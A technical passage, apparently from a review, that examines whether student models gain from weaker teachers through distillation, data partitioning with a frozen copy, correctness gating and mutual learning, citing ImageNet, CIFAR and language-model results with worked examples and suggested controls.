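All these explanations predict that a student can gain from a weaker teacher, so we can't tell which is right by observing a gain. It is more informative to replace the teacher with something that lacks one of its properties.

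| Replacement for the teacher | Prediction if only soft targets matter | Prediction if the teacher's features matter |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing of equal strength | Same gain | Little or no gain |
| Teacher with shuffled wrong-class probabilities | Same gain | Smaller gain |
| Teacher with the student's own seed and data | Same gain | Little gain |

The control has equal strength if it gives wrong tokens the same total target probability as the real teacher does. If a teacher gives wrong tokens 60% of its probability on average and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the matching control moves 12% of the target to wrong tokens. A stricter version matches the amount for each token separately, because a teacher also provides information about which tokens are hard to predict. For a fair comparison, the researcher should try as many settings of the control as of the real teacher.

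The same-seed control works only when the teacher is the same size as the student, because models of different sizes cannot share starting parameters. The control can still show how much of a twin's gain comes from having learned different features. For a weaker teacher, the twin is the more useful comparison.

Lu and Liu use a different kind of evidence to argue that distillation does more than label smoothing. They sorted tokens by how uncertain the baseline student was about them, and found that distillation improved perplexity by 0–1% on the easiest tokens and 4–12% on the hardest. According to their formula, label smoothing should help most on easy tokens. But they did not train a student with label smoothing, and a teacher's soft targets vary from token to token, so they could regularize differently from label smoothing's even spread.

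They also counted something close to positive and negative flips, treating a model as right if the true token was among its ten most likely predictions. These are the approximate results for four teachers trained on 50 billion tokens.

| True token in the top ten of | Share of tokens | Change in the student's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 68% | About 0% |
| Teacher only | 2–5% | 30–40% better |
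| Baseline student only | 2–4% | 55–65% worse |
| Neither model | 23% | About 10% better |

The improvement seems to come more from the tokens that neither model had right than from those that only the teacher had right, which Lu and Liu credit for it. Perplexity is based on an average of logarithms, so each group of tokens contributes its share of the total multiplied by its change in the logarithm. Using the middle of each range, the teacher-only tokens lower the average loss by about 0.015, but the baseline-only tokens raise it by about 0.014, nearly canceling that gain. The tokens that neither model had right lower it by about 0.024. The teacher may still have provided useful information about those tokens, for example by ranking the true one twelfth instead of fortieth, but better-calibrated uncertainty could have the same effect.

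Selection also inflates the teacher-only figure. The baseline run did badly on the teacher-only tokens partly through bad luck, so a second run without a teacher would also do better on them. For the same reason, it would do worse on the baseline-only tokens. A fair test of complementary knowledge would choose the positive flips using one set of runs, then train new students, some with the weaker teacher, some with a twin and some with matched label smoothing. The weaker teacher has contributed something of its own only if its students gain more on those flips than the others do.

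## Distilling only where the weaker teacher is more reliable

Plain distillation trains a student to imitate its teacher on every image. Roth and colleagues instead use a method they call data partitioning, which splits the training images into two groups. The student learns from the teacher on images where the teacher does better. On the rest, it learns from a frozen copy of itself to preserve its old behaviour.

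### The procedure

1. Before training, copy the student and freeze the copy's parameters.
2. Run each batch of images through the teacher, the copy and the student.
3. For each image, compare the probabilities that the teacher and the copy give to the correct class.
4. Train the student to match the output of whichever gives the higher probability. In a tie, use the copy.

With $y_i$ for the correct class of image $x_i$, the comparison gives a mask that is 1 where the student should follow the teacher and 0 elsewhere:

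$$m_i = \mathbb{1}\big[\,p_{\text{teacher}}(y_i \mid x_i) > p_{\text{copy}}(y_i \mid x_i)\,\big]$$

The loss over $n$ images is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{T^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\, m_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}^{(T)} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}^{(T)}\big) + (1-m_i)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{copy}}^{(T)} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}^{(T)}\big)\Big]$$

The loss has no true-label term. Roth and colleagues tried adding one with up to half the weight, but got the best results without it. The method uses the labels only to choose which model the student follows. It adds no settings to those of plain distillation, and they used the same temperature (1) and learning rate (0.0001) for all pairs.

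The table works through four photographs, with probabilities listed in the order cat, fox, dog. The cat and fox photographs are the ones used earlier to show why plain distillation fails.

| Photograph | Frozen copy | Teacher | True class, copy | True class, teacher | Student follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Teacher |
| Fox | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Copy |
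| Spaniel | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Copy |
| Husky | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.55, 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Teacher |

The student learns the teacher's correct answer for the cat, a positive flip, and keeps its own answer for the fox, a negative flip. Both models classify the spaniel correctly, but the copy is more certain than the teacher, so the student no longer loses confidence by imitating the teacher.

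Both models misclassify the husky. The teacher answers "fox", but the student still follows it because the teacher gives "dog" a higher probability than the student does. If the student fully imitated the teacher, it would replace one wrong answer with another, so accuracy would not change. It would be closer to the correct answer, though, because the logit gap between "dog" and the leading class would shrink from 1.61 to 1.01.

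At the start of training the student and the copy are identical, so the loss is zero on the fox and the spaniel. It is 0.37 on the cat and 0.14 on the husky, for an average of 0.13. The first update therefore comes entirely from images where the student follows the teacher. Suppose this update also changes the student's output on the fox photograph to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The loss on the fox rises to 0.05, and reducing it pushes "fox" back up towards 0.60. Plain distillation would have kept pushing "fox" down towards 0.20.

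Neither the teacher nor the copy changes during training, so the split stays fixed. Jain and colleagues also train the teacher, and they update their split as the models improve.

### Choosing without labels

A label-free version replaces the probability of the correct class with the highest probability each model gives to any class. The student follows the more confident model, even when that model is wrong.

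Among the four photographs, this changes only the decision on the fox. The teacher's highest probability there is 0.70 and the copy's is 0.60, so the student now adopts the teacher's wrong answer. The label-free version cannot avoid this mistake because each model gives the same output for the fox as for the cat, where following the teacher is correct. It can work only if a model that is right tends to be more confident than one that is wrong.

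On ImageNet, selection by confidence usually picked the model that was right. Roth and colleagues found that it chose the teacher for 72% of positive flips, where only the teacher is right, and for 9% of negative flips, where only the student is right. If the same shares held for ViT-S learning from ViT-T, ViT-S would follow its teacher to a right answer on 3.3% of all images and to a wrong one on 0.7%. Under plain distillation, these figures are 4.6% and 7.9%.

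The version with labels can also assign a flip to the wrong model, but only in unclear cases. A model that gives the correct class a probability above 0.5 must predict that class. So if the mask picks the teacher when the teacher is wrong and the student is right, both models must have given the correct class a probability of at most 0.5.

### Results on ImageNet

Across the 400 pairs used to test plain distillation, partitioning raised the share of teachers that improved their student from 32.5% to 92.5%. Weight interpolation, the best of the earlier remedies, reached about 80%. Any gain, however small, counts as a success, so a method that changed accuracy only by chance would score around 50%.

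The table gives each student's transfer gain in the full ImageNet runs, in percentage points, averaged over all four teachers and separately for the two weakest, ResMLP-36 (79.8%) and CoaT-lite-mini (79.1%).

| Student | With labels, all four | With labels, ResMLP-36 | With labels, CoaT | Label-free, all four | Label-free, ResMLP-36 | Label-free, CoaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt (84.6%) | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.12 | +0.28 | +0.22 | +0.09 |
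| XCiT-P16 (82.9%) | +0.65 | +0.36 | +0.42 | +0.96 | +0.57 | +0.52 |
| ResNetV2 (82.8%) | +0.23 | +0.28 | +0.13 | +0.23 | +0.29 | +0.11 |
| PiT-B (82.4%) | +0.55 | +0.31 | +0.31 | +0.95 | +0.43 | +0.45 |
| Mixer-B16 (82.3%) | +0.15 | +0.11 | −0.05 | +0.17 | +0.07 | −0.02 |
| SeNet154 (81.2%) | +0.27 | +0.22 | +0.48 | +0.25 | +0.09 | +0.38 |
| ResMLP-24 (80.8%) | +0.33 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
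| PiT-XS (78.2%) | +0.40 | +0.37 | +0.23 | +0.35 | +0.29 | +0.08 |

PiT-B gained 0.31 points from ResMLP-36, a teacher 2.7 points weaker, and ConvNeXt gained 0.26 points from the same teacher despite a gap of 4.8 points. Across the 15 pairs with a weaker teacher, students gained an average of 0.25 points with labels and 0.26 without, and only Mixer-B16 with CoaT-lite-mini lost accuracy. Under plain distillation, students in these pairs lost an average of 0.55 points.

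Many of the individual gains are close to the margin of error, which is about ±0.15 points if 3% of the test images switch between right and wrong. Nearly all 15 results go in the same direction, which is stronger evidence than any single result, although they share the same test images and only three teachers.

The label-free version's overall advantage comes from two students, XCiT-P16 and PiT-B, which gained much more without labels, mainly from the two strongest teachers. XCiT-P16, for example, gained 1.45 points from VOLO-D2 (85.2%) without labels and 0.90 with them. Plain distillation from VOLO-D2 gave it 1.40, so partitioning with labels may limit these students' gains when the teacher is stronger. For the other six students, the two versions differ by at most 0.05 points on average.

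Roth and colleagues also measured how the flips changed. Because the teacher is fixed, the transfer gain must equal the fall in positive flips plus the rise in negative flips. For XCiT-P16, positive flips fell by 0.74 points and negative flips fell by 0.08, which matches its gain of 0.65 up to rounding. Across the eight students, positive flips fell by 0.16 to 0.74 points, while negative flips changed by no more than 0.13. The students therefore corrected some of their errors on examples the teacher got right, with very little net loss on examples it got wrong.

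Results were similar on three smaller collections of bird species, car models and everyday objects. But the charts for these collections, and the chart relating gains to the accuracy gap on ImageNet, show the average of only the best quarter of results in each range, so they show what good pairs can achieve and overstate the typical gain.

Alballa and Canini's independent test of partitioning, on their ten CIFAR-10 models, was less favourable. Partitioning did about as well as plain distillation for most ways of dividing the data between the models, and much worse when 91% of each model's training images came from one class. Both methods were vulnerable to weak teachers. A model trained almost entirely on one class can be confidently wrong about the others, which causes errors in the label-free version they used in most of these runs.

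Their baseline was also harder to beat because it already had some protection against forgetting. It gave the true labels half the weight when the student trained on its own data, and it included a copy of the student as a second teacher when the images came from elsewhere. The student also had far fewer examples to learn from than on ImageNet, since the separate transfer sets contained 500 to 5,000 images.

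### Why most positive flips remain

Even much weaker teachers in the survey of 466 pairs had positive flips on about 2% of images, so the average student's gain of 0.25 points was probably no more than an eighth of the gain available.

Imperfect masks explain part of the shortfall. When the mask assigns a positive flip to the frozen copy, training reinforces the student's wrong answer. With the 72% and 9% shares, a student that learned everything in its targets would gain 2.6 points from ViT-T (0.72 × 4.6 minus 0.09 × 7.9) instead of the full 4.6. A gain of 2.6 points is still ten times the average gain from weaker teachers, so other causes must matter more.

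Retention also limits learning. The student has to match the teacher's targets on some images and the copy's on others, and the two kinds of image often look alike. If the cat and fox photographs produce similar internal features, a small change to the parameters cannot easily raise the probability of "cat" on one and preserve the prediction of "fox" on the other. Roth and colleagues attribute the shortfall to this trade-off between learning and retention.

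A third limit is generalisation. The student follows the teacher on training images, but the researchers count flips on test images. To correct a test image, the student has to learn a pattern from the training images that also applies to it, such as a marking that separates two breeds of dog. If the flip arose from a lucky training run, there is no such pattern to learn, so the student could match the teacher on every training image and still get that test image wrong.

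Both models have also already seen the training images with their labels, so they are likely to be right more often on these than on new images. This leaves fewer positive flips to learn from. Using a separate set of labelled images would avoid this problem, and using unlabelled images with the label-free version might too.

### Which classes and which students benefit

If the student's gains come from the teacher's expertise, they should be largest in the classes with the most positive flips. Roth and colleagues tested this with a transfer rate, the student's improvement on a class divided by the number of positive flips in that class. They ranked the classes for each teacher-student pair by positive flips and compared the top few with the rest. The student was almost certain to acquire the teacher's knowledge in the top classes, and the transfer rate fell as they included classes with fewer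 flips.

They argue that the rate would be the same in every class if the transfer had no preference for the teacher's areas of expertise. This holds only if the student forgets nothing. Suppose a student learns 30% of the positive flips in every class and forgets 2% of its correct answers. A class with 10 flips and 30 correct answers gains 3 and loses 0.6, a net gain of 24% of its flips. A class with 2 flips and 40 correct answers gains 0.6 and loses 0.8, so its rate is −10%. The rate can therefore fall even when the student learns the same share of flips in every class.

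Uniform learning could explain a rate near 100% in the top classes, though, only if the student learned nearly every flip in every class. The result suggests that concentrated knowledge transfers better than scattered knowledge. A teacher with a narrow specialty supplies many related examples that push the student in the same direction, which isolated flips do not. The 400 pairs in this analysis include many strong teachers, so the rate for weak teachers alone could differ.

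The student also affects how much knowledge transfers. Transfer rates rose with the number of parameters in all the model families that Roth and colleagues tested, even when they compared students of the same family and similar accuracy. A larger network may be better able to change its output on some images without affecting others. Convolutional networks, especially small ones, lost more of their old knowledge than transformers did.

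Larger models did not always gain more. In the full ImageNet runs, the transformers XCiT-P16 and PiT-B, with 189 and 74 million parameters, had the two largest average gains with labels. But PiT-XS, a transformer with 11 million parameters, gained more than SeNet154, a convolutional network with 115 million.

### Several teachers

Different teachers may know different things, so a student might gain more from several than from one. Roth and colleagues compared three ways of combining them, using the version with labels:

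- **Sequential transfer** uses one teacher after another. After each one, the improved student supplies a new frozen copy, so the next stage also protects what it has just learned.
- **Parallel transfer** uses all the teachers at once. For each image, the student follows whichever teacher gives the correct class the highest probability, or the frozen copy if that does better than all of them.
- **Weight averaging** trains a separate student from each teacher and then averages the students' parameters.

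Three students each learned from the same three teachers, two strong (SWSL-ResNeXt101 and VOLO-D2) and one weak (ResMLP-36). The table gives their transfer gains in points.

| Student | Average single teacher | Best single teacher | Sequential | Parallel | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-P16 (82.9%) | +0.73 | +0.93 | +0.97 | +0.91 | +0.63 |
| Twins (83.7%) | +0.22 | +0.26 | +0.65 | +0.30 | +0.21 |
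| PiT-B (82.4%) | +0.64 | +0.86 | +1.04 | +0.77 | +0.69 |

Sequential transfer did best for every student. Roth and colleagues report an average improvement of 59% over the best single teacher, but most of that comes from Twins, whose gain rose 150% from a low base. In points, the average gain rose from 0.68 to 0.89. Sequential transfer also trained each student for 60 epochs instead of 20, so a fair comparison would give the best single teacher 60 epochs as well.

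Parallel transfer leaves too few images for retention. If each of three teachers beat the copy on 30% of the images, independently of the others, the copy would be the best model on only 34% of them, down from 70% with one teacher. Averaging the weights of three students did no better than transfer from a typical single teacher. Roth and colleagues suspect that the students' weights had become too different to combine well.

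The student gained from each teacher in every order, but each teacher added less than the one before. Forgetting increased as the student moved further from its original parameters, and it was worse when the strongest teacher came first. Starting with a weaker teacher moves the student more slowly.

Alballa and Canini pooled ten CIFAR-10 models by class instead of by image, giving each teacher a separate weight for each class based on its accuracy there compared with the other teachers and the student. They started from the best model and used 5,000 unlabelled images. When the teachers had very different mixes of classes, and so specialised, the class weights raised final accuracy from 57.8% to 67.6%. When the data were evenly divided, the weights added noise and lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 72.4%.

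### Gating by correctness or margin

Partitioning compares the teacher with the student. Other methods look only at whether the teacher is right, or how clearly. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *JetCoRD*, use both to classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce at the Large Hadron Collider. Each training example gets a weight

$$r_i = \mathbb{1}[\text{teacher right on } x_i]\cdot \sigma(5\, g_i)$$

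where $g_i$ is the gap between the teacher's two highest logits and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The weight multiplies the distillation loss. It is zero where the teacher is wrong, 0.5 where the teacher is right but nearly undecided, and close to 1 where it is clearly right.

For the cat and the fox, this weight leads to the same choices as partitioning with labels. On the husky it is zero, so the student does not learn the teacher's wrong answer. But on the spaniel it is almost 1, and the distillation term pulls the student's confidence from 0.90 towards the teacher's 0.70. A gate based only on the teacher lets a weaker teacher lower the student's confidence on examples both get right, which are usually most of the data.

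The gate barely changed overall accuracy. On a ten-class test with 20 million jets, the teacher scored 86.05% and the student 86.06%. Changes in individual classes ranged from a gain of 0.80 points to a loss of 0.75. Gao and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the student's inputs. The student receives only the frozen teacher's embedding and logits, and larger classifiers trained on the same embedding did no better than the teacher. Gating cannot help if neither model has knowledge that the other lacks.

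A more elaborate gate may not identify the teacher's errors any better either. *JetCoRD* also trains a small network as a gate, which estimates when to trust the teacher without seeing the label. On the ten-class data, the teacher's highest class probability separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than this gate did. On a second dataset, the two were equally good.

Restricting distillation to images that the teacher gets right can even lower the student's accuracy. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, one ResNet-18 learned from another and from the true labels. Distilling only where the teacher was right gave 68.5% accuracy, compared with 69.7% from labels alone. Distilling on all images, with six times the weight where the teacher was right, gave 69.5% and left far fewer positive flips (2.4% instead of 5.3%). The paper concludes that the student has to be trained on the teacher's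 outputs for all images to reproduce the teacher's correct answers. Its students started from scratch and had no frozen copy to follow on the remaining images, so the result does not carry over directly to partitioning.

A related method, from *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025), updates a classifier when its list of classes grows. The final model distils from both the old model and a new one trained on all the classes, with an emphasis on the correct predictions of each. The training loss also favours larger margins for the old classes. With a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the error rate on the old classes fell from 28.4% to 24.7%, but the error rate on all classes only fell from 32.9% to 32.8%. As in the jet experiment, most of the improvement on some classes came at the expense of others.

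One can also select part of the teacher's output instead of selecting images. In *Learning Beyond Full Imitation*, Yuan and Tao (2026) keep the student's lead over every wrong class and let it learn only how the teacher ranks the wrong classes. Suppose the student gives the correct class 0.90 and two wrong classes 0.07 and 0.03, while the teacher gives 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. Copying the teacher would cut the correct class to 0.40. The student can instead adopt the teacher's 5:7 ratio between the wrong classes if it raises the correct class to at least 0.946. At 0.946, the correct class is still 30 times as likely as the second wrong class, and its lead over the first grows.

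This method reached 88.05% on CIFAR-100, 0.47 points above standard distillation, but removing the step that protects the student's lead gave almost the same accuracy. The gain seems to come from separating the ranking of wrong classes from the teacher's confidence rather than from the protection.

### Could extra training explain the gain?

Partitioning with labels uses the correct answer to choose each target. The chosen target therefore gives the correct class at least as much probability as either model does, even though the loss has no label term. Some of the gain could come from the labels rather than from the teacher.

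The label-free results count against this explanation, because the average gain from weaker teachers was just as large without labels. Adding a true-label term also made partitioning worse in the search for settings. But the labels still had an indirect influence, because both models were trained on them with these same images and their outputs reflect that training.

An experiment in *Positive-Congruent Training* shows how much labels alone can sometimes achieve. A ResNet-50 learned from the true labels, with or without help from a weaker ResNet-18 (69.8% accuracy). In one version, the only help was doubling the weight of every image that ResNet-18 classified correctly, without using its probabilities.

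| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Positive flips remaining |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 74.2% | 4.9% |
| True labels, double weight where ResNet-18 is right | 75.6% | 3.8% |
| True labels and distillation, extra weight where ResNet-18 is right | 73.7% | 2.9% |

Reweighting the labels raised accuracy by 1.4 points, while distillation lowered it by half a point. Doubling the weight also makes the training steps larger, which could explain some of the improvement. The effect was not reliable, since the same reweighting lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Still, a study that reports a gain from a teacher's probabilities should check whether weighting the labels in the same way would have worked as well.

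Regularization is another possible explanation. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models on images, sound and text. In one control, they replaced the teacher with a target that gives every class the same probability. Students trained on this uninformative target often improved more than students trained with a real teacher.

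When students did become more like a real teacher, their agreement rose more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones. Part of this difference may arise because agreement on wrong answers starts lower. If two models already agree on 90% of the images that the teacher gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong, agreement has six times as much room to rise on the errors. The difference is still a reason to use masks, which keep many of those errors out of the student's targets. The students in these experiments started untrained, so the results do not show how much of the gain from partitioning is regularization.

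Partitioning helps to separate the explanations. If every image went to the frozen copy, the loss would be zero from the start and the student would have nothing to learn, so any gain must begin with the teacher's outputs. The fall in positive flips, with almost no net change on images the teacher gets wrong, also suggests that the gain comes from the teacher. But images the teacher gets right tend to be easier, so a general improvement would show up there first.

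None of this shows that a weaker teacher was necessary. None of the 32 full ImageNet pairs used a twin of the student as the teacher, and a twin might have produced the same gain with the same masks and training budget.

### Checklist for using partitioning

1. Set aside two labelled sets that neither model has trained on, one for making choices and one for the final measurement.
2. On the first set, count the positive and negative flips that the mask sends to the teacher. If the negative ones outnumber the positive ones, choose another teacher or use labels for the mask.
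3. Start with temperature 1, a small learning rate and no true-label term, and keep the original student.
4. Run the same number of steps with true labels only, with a twin as the teacher, and with a random mask that sends equally many images to the teacher.
5. With several teachers, train on them in sequence, weakest first, and give the best single teacher the same total number of epochs for comparison.
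6. On the second set, report flips in both directions as well as accuracy, and compare the result with an ensemble of the two models. Keep the original student if the gain is within the margin of error.

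## Training unequal models to teach each other

In partitioning, the weaker teacher stays frozen, so it gives the student the same wrong answers throughout training. Mutual learning trains both models at once, with each teaching the other, so the weaker model can correct some of its mistakes along the way.

### One update step

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Mutual Learning*, set out the procedure for two networks that both start untrained. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for their output probabilities and $y$ for the true label, the losses are

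$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathrm{CE}(y, p_1) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_2 \,\|\, p_1), \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = \mathrm{CE}(y, p_2) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2)$$

Each training step has four parts:

1. Run the same batch of images through both networks.
2. Update the first network with $\mathcal{L}_1$, treating the second network's probabilities as fixed.
3. Run the batch through the first network again to get its new probabilities.
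4. Update the second network with $\mathcal{L}_2$, using those new probabilities as its target.

The two terms in each loss have equal weight, so each network trains towards the average of the true label and the other network's output. The table shows each network's target for the fox photograph, which the stronger network gets right and the weaker one gets wrong. Each target is calculated from the other network's starting probabilities.

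| | Cat | Fox | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger network's output | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Weaker network's output | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Target for the stronger network | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Target for the weaker network | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The weaker network has much further to move. Once it has gone halfway, it gives "fox" 0.50, and the stronger network's target for "fox" rises from 0.60 to 0.75. With a frozen teacher, the target would have stayed at 0.60.

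### Small and large networks from scratch

Zhang and colleagues paired three networks on CIFAR-100: ResNet-32 with 0.5 million parameters, MobileNet with 3.3 million and Wide ResNet with 36.5 million. Trained alone, they scored 69.0%, 73.7% and 78.7%. The table gives the change in percentage points from training in pairs.

| Larger network | Partner | Larger network's gain | Partner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
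| Wide ResNet | ResNet-32 | +0.27 | +1.74 |
| Wide ResNet | MobileNet | +1.59 | +3.74 |
| MobileNet | ResNet-32 | +2.48 | +2.11 |
| Wide ResNet | Wide ResNet | +1.59 | +1.39 |
| MobileNet | MobileNet | +2.56 | +2.45 |

Every network gained, including the larger one in each unequal pair, though a gain of 0.27 points is only 27 test images. As with one-way distillation from scratch, training with a twin helped about as much as training with the weaker partner, so these gains are not evidence that the smaller network had special knowledge. However, a smaller partner takes less compute to train than a twin.

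Regularization could explain part of the benefit. ResNet-32 spread its probability much more widely over the classes after mutual learning, with an average entropy of 1.71 on the training images instead of 0.26. But a general method for favouring high entropy helped much less. On Market-1501, where a network matches photographs of the same pedestrian from different cameras, MobileNet scored 50.2 out of 100 when trained alone, 50.9 with that method and 54.7 with mutual learning.

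Mutual learning also seemed to beat distillation from a finished teacher. ResNet-32 reached 70.7% when it trained alongside Wide ResNet, but only 69.5% when it copied a fully trained one. In *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018), Anil, Pereyra and colleagues traced this difference to the choice of teacher. They reproduced the 69.5% with a Wide ResNet that got nearly all its training images right, so its outputs added little to the labels. With a different saved version of the same teacher, ordinary distillation also reached 70.7%.

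### Codistillation at scale

Anil and colleagues trained a language model on Common Crawl, a large collection of web text, and found that going from 128 to 256 GPUs brought no further speed-up. So they used the second 128 GPUs to train another copy of the model. In their method, called codistillation, each copy learned from the true next token and from the other copy's predictions. The copies started learning from each other only after training was under way, because early predictions contain little useful information.

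The copies needed only occasional updates from each other, so each group of GPUs loaded the other copy's saved parameters every 50 steps and computed that copy's predictions locally. This way, the model reached the ordinary run's best validation error in half as many steps. On ImageNet, two networks reached 75% accuracy after 5,250 steps, compared with 7,250 for one network trained alone.

These copies had the same design, but one of the experiments also matters for unequal pairs. Codistillation helped a great deal when the two copies trained on different parts of the text, but it did only slightly better than ordinary training when both trained on the same text. Two kinds of label smoothing did not reproduce the gain. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from each copy getting information about text it had not trained on.

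### Recent uses with language models

Differences in training data also matter in fine-tuning. In *Adaptive Mutual Distillation for Balanced Multi-Task Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B on mathematics, medicine and law. One copy drew examples in proportion to the size of each dataset, and the other drew more from the small datasets. Trained separately, they averaged 22.8% and 23.0% on six benchmarks. Mutual distillation raised these averages to 24.1% and 23.9%. When both copies used the same mix, three of the four models in the comparison did worse than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

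Li, Feng and colleagues then let the weight on the partner's predictions vary by subject and direction. Every 1,000 steps, they ran three short trial runs with lower, unchanged and higher weights. For each subject, they kept the weight that gave the receiving model the best validation score. Over three seeds, both copies averaged 24.6%.

Models can also teach each other in words. *Be My Tutor* (Byeon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) used versions of Qwen3-8B that were each stronger in a different science. One model answers a question, and another writes a critique that does not reveal the answer. A copy of the first model then sees the critique, along with a correct answer from the first model's own attempts if there is one. The first model trains to match the copy's probabilities without seeing the critique or the correct answer.

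In one pair of language models, a materials specialist improved in its own subject by learning from a weaker physics specialist, which scored 9 points lower in materials science and also lower on average over the two subjects. The materials specialist's score in materials science rose from 65.1% to 70.5%. When it trained alone on the same questions, it scored 67.8% with one method and 62.2% with the same kind of self-distillation but no critiques.

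The critiques can also make correct answers wrong. Byeon and colleagues let a model tutor only if its combined relative shortfall from the best score in each subject was at most 20%. Critiques from excluded tutors made correct answers wrong 2.4 times as often as critiques from admitted ones, and 1.4 times as often even in the excluded tutors' stronger subject.

When two models differ greatly in size, training them together can leave the larger one less accurate than training it alone. *CoDistill-GRPO* (Kwon, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters together on mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. The small model wrote the solutions that both models trained on, and was also rewarded for matching what the large model would have written. It averaged up to 49.9% on four benchmarks, compared with 47.1% when trained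 alone. The large model improved from 42.8% to 53.7%, but it reached 57.9% when trained alone. Some extra solo training after the joint training brought it to 57.3%. Kwon and colleagues present the benefit for the large model as speed, since each training step took about 18% less time.

### Choosing the teacher for each image

In plain mutual learning, each model learns to imitate the other on every input, including those the other gets wrong. In *Knowledge Transfer Graph for Deep Collaborative Learning*, Minami, Hirakawa and colleagues (2019) ran an automated search over ways for networks to teach each other. To maximise a small network's accuracy when paired with a large one, the search selected a method in which the large network teaches on every image and the small one teaches only on images it gets right. The small network's accuracy was only 0.17 points higher than with plain mutual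 learning, which is less than the variation between runs.

Jain and colleagues applied selection in both directions to models that had already finished training. For each image, the model with the higher probability for the correct class is the teacher and the other is the student. Write

$$m = \mathbb{1}\big[\,p_1(y \mid x) > p_2(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

so that $m$ is 1 when the first model teaches. The losses are

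$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathrm{CE}(y, p_1) + (1-m)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_2 \,\|\, p_1), \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = \mathrm{CE}(y, p_2) + m\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2)$$

The training program runs each batch through both models, computes $m$ for every image from their current outputs, and updates both models. For each image, the teacher trains only on the true label, while the student trains on the label and the teacher's output. The models can switch roles the next time the image comes up. Jain and colleagues trained for 20 epochs with a learning rate of 0.000001, a hundredth of the rate used for partitioning.

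Neither model has a frozen copy, so the true-label loss has to preserve what each has already learned. It also changes the target when both models are wrong. On the husky photograph, the weaker model is still the teacher, but averaging its output with the label gives a target of 0.60 for "dog", so the stronger model trains towards the right answer.

### Results for trained models

Jain and colleagues trained 11 pairs of ImageNet models and also ran one-way partitioning in both directions for comparison. The table gives the stronger model's transfer gain in points. The last column compares its gain from mutual training with the gain from averaging the two original models' outputs.

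| Stronger model | Weaker partner | Mutual training | One-way partitioning | Share of ensemble's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWSL-ResNeXt101 (84.3%) | PiT-B (82.3%) | +0.23 | +0.34 | 25% |
| SWSL-ResNeXt101 (84.3%) | DINOv2 (81.3%) | +0.43 | +0.54 | 53% |
| MAE (83.4%) | DINOv2 (81.3%) | +0.43 | +0.31 | 45% |
| MambaVision-T2 (82.5%) | DINOv2 (81.3%) | +0.06 | +0.04 | 3% |
| SeNet154 (81.4%) | CoaT-lite-mini (78.9%) | +0.48 | +0.48 | 49% |
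| DINOv2 (81.3%) | CoaT-lite-mini (78.9%) | +1.38 | +0.69 | 97% |
| ResMLP-36 (79.6%) | PiT-XS (77.9%) | +0.25 | +0.09 | 41% |
| ViT-B (79.2%) | ViT-S (78.8%) | +1.16 | +0.61 | 88% |
| ViT-B (79.2%) | ViT-T (75.5%) | +1.39 | +0.49 | 124% |
| CoaT-lite-mini (78.9%) | PiT-XS (77.9%) | +0.43 | +0.17 | 38% |
| ViT-S (78.8%) | ViT-T (75.5%) | +0.83 | +0.34 | 99% |

All 22 models improved with mutual training, and 19 improved more than they did with one-way partitioning. The three exceptions were each the stronger model in their pair, and one fell short by a negligible margin. On average, the stronger models gained 0.64 points with mutual training and 0.37 with partitioning, while the weaker models gained 0.90 and 0.60.

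ViT-B gained more from ViT-T than from ViT-S, although ViT-S is larger and more accurate. Repeated runs varied by less than 0.01 points, so training noise does not explain the difference. However, the difference amounts to about 110 test images, and every run started from the same pretrained models and used the same test set.

The comparison with partitioning is slightly uneven because mutual training included a true-label loss and the one-way runs did not. Jain and colleagues left the loss out of the one-way runs because it made partitioning worse in their tests, but it may still account for some of the gains from mutual training. DINOv2 gained between 1.38 and 1.59 points with four partners whose accuracies ranged from 78.9% to 84.3%. If the partner supplied most of the gain, the gain would probably vary more. DINOv2 first learned from images without class labels, so further training on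 ImageNet labels might have helped it even without a partner. A control run without a partner would show how much of the gain came from that training.

The changes for ViT-S and ViT-T are better evidence of an exchange. The share of images that both models get right rose from 70.9% to 73.1%, while the share that only one gets right fell from 12.5% to 10.1%. Their oracle accuracy, the share that at least one gets right, stayed at about 83%, so each model moved closer to what the pair could already do. Extra training alone should also have reduced the share that both get wrong, which barely changed.

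Jain and colleagues write that models recover more than half of the ensemble's performance in most cases, but only 6 of their 22 results are above half. The ensemble of the two original models beat the improved stronger model in 10 of the 11 pairs. The exception is ViT-B with ViT-T, where the improved ViT-B reached 80.5% and the ensemble 80.3%.

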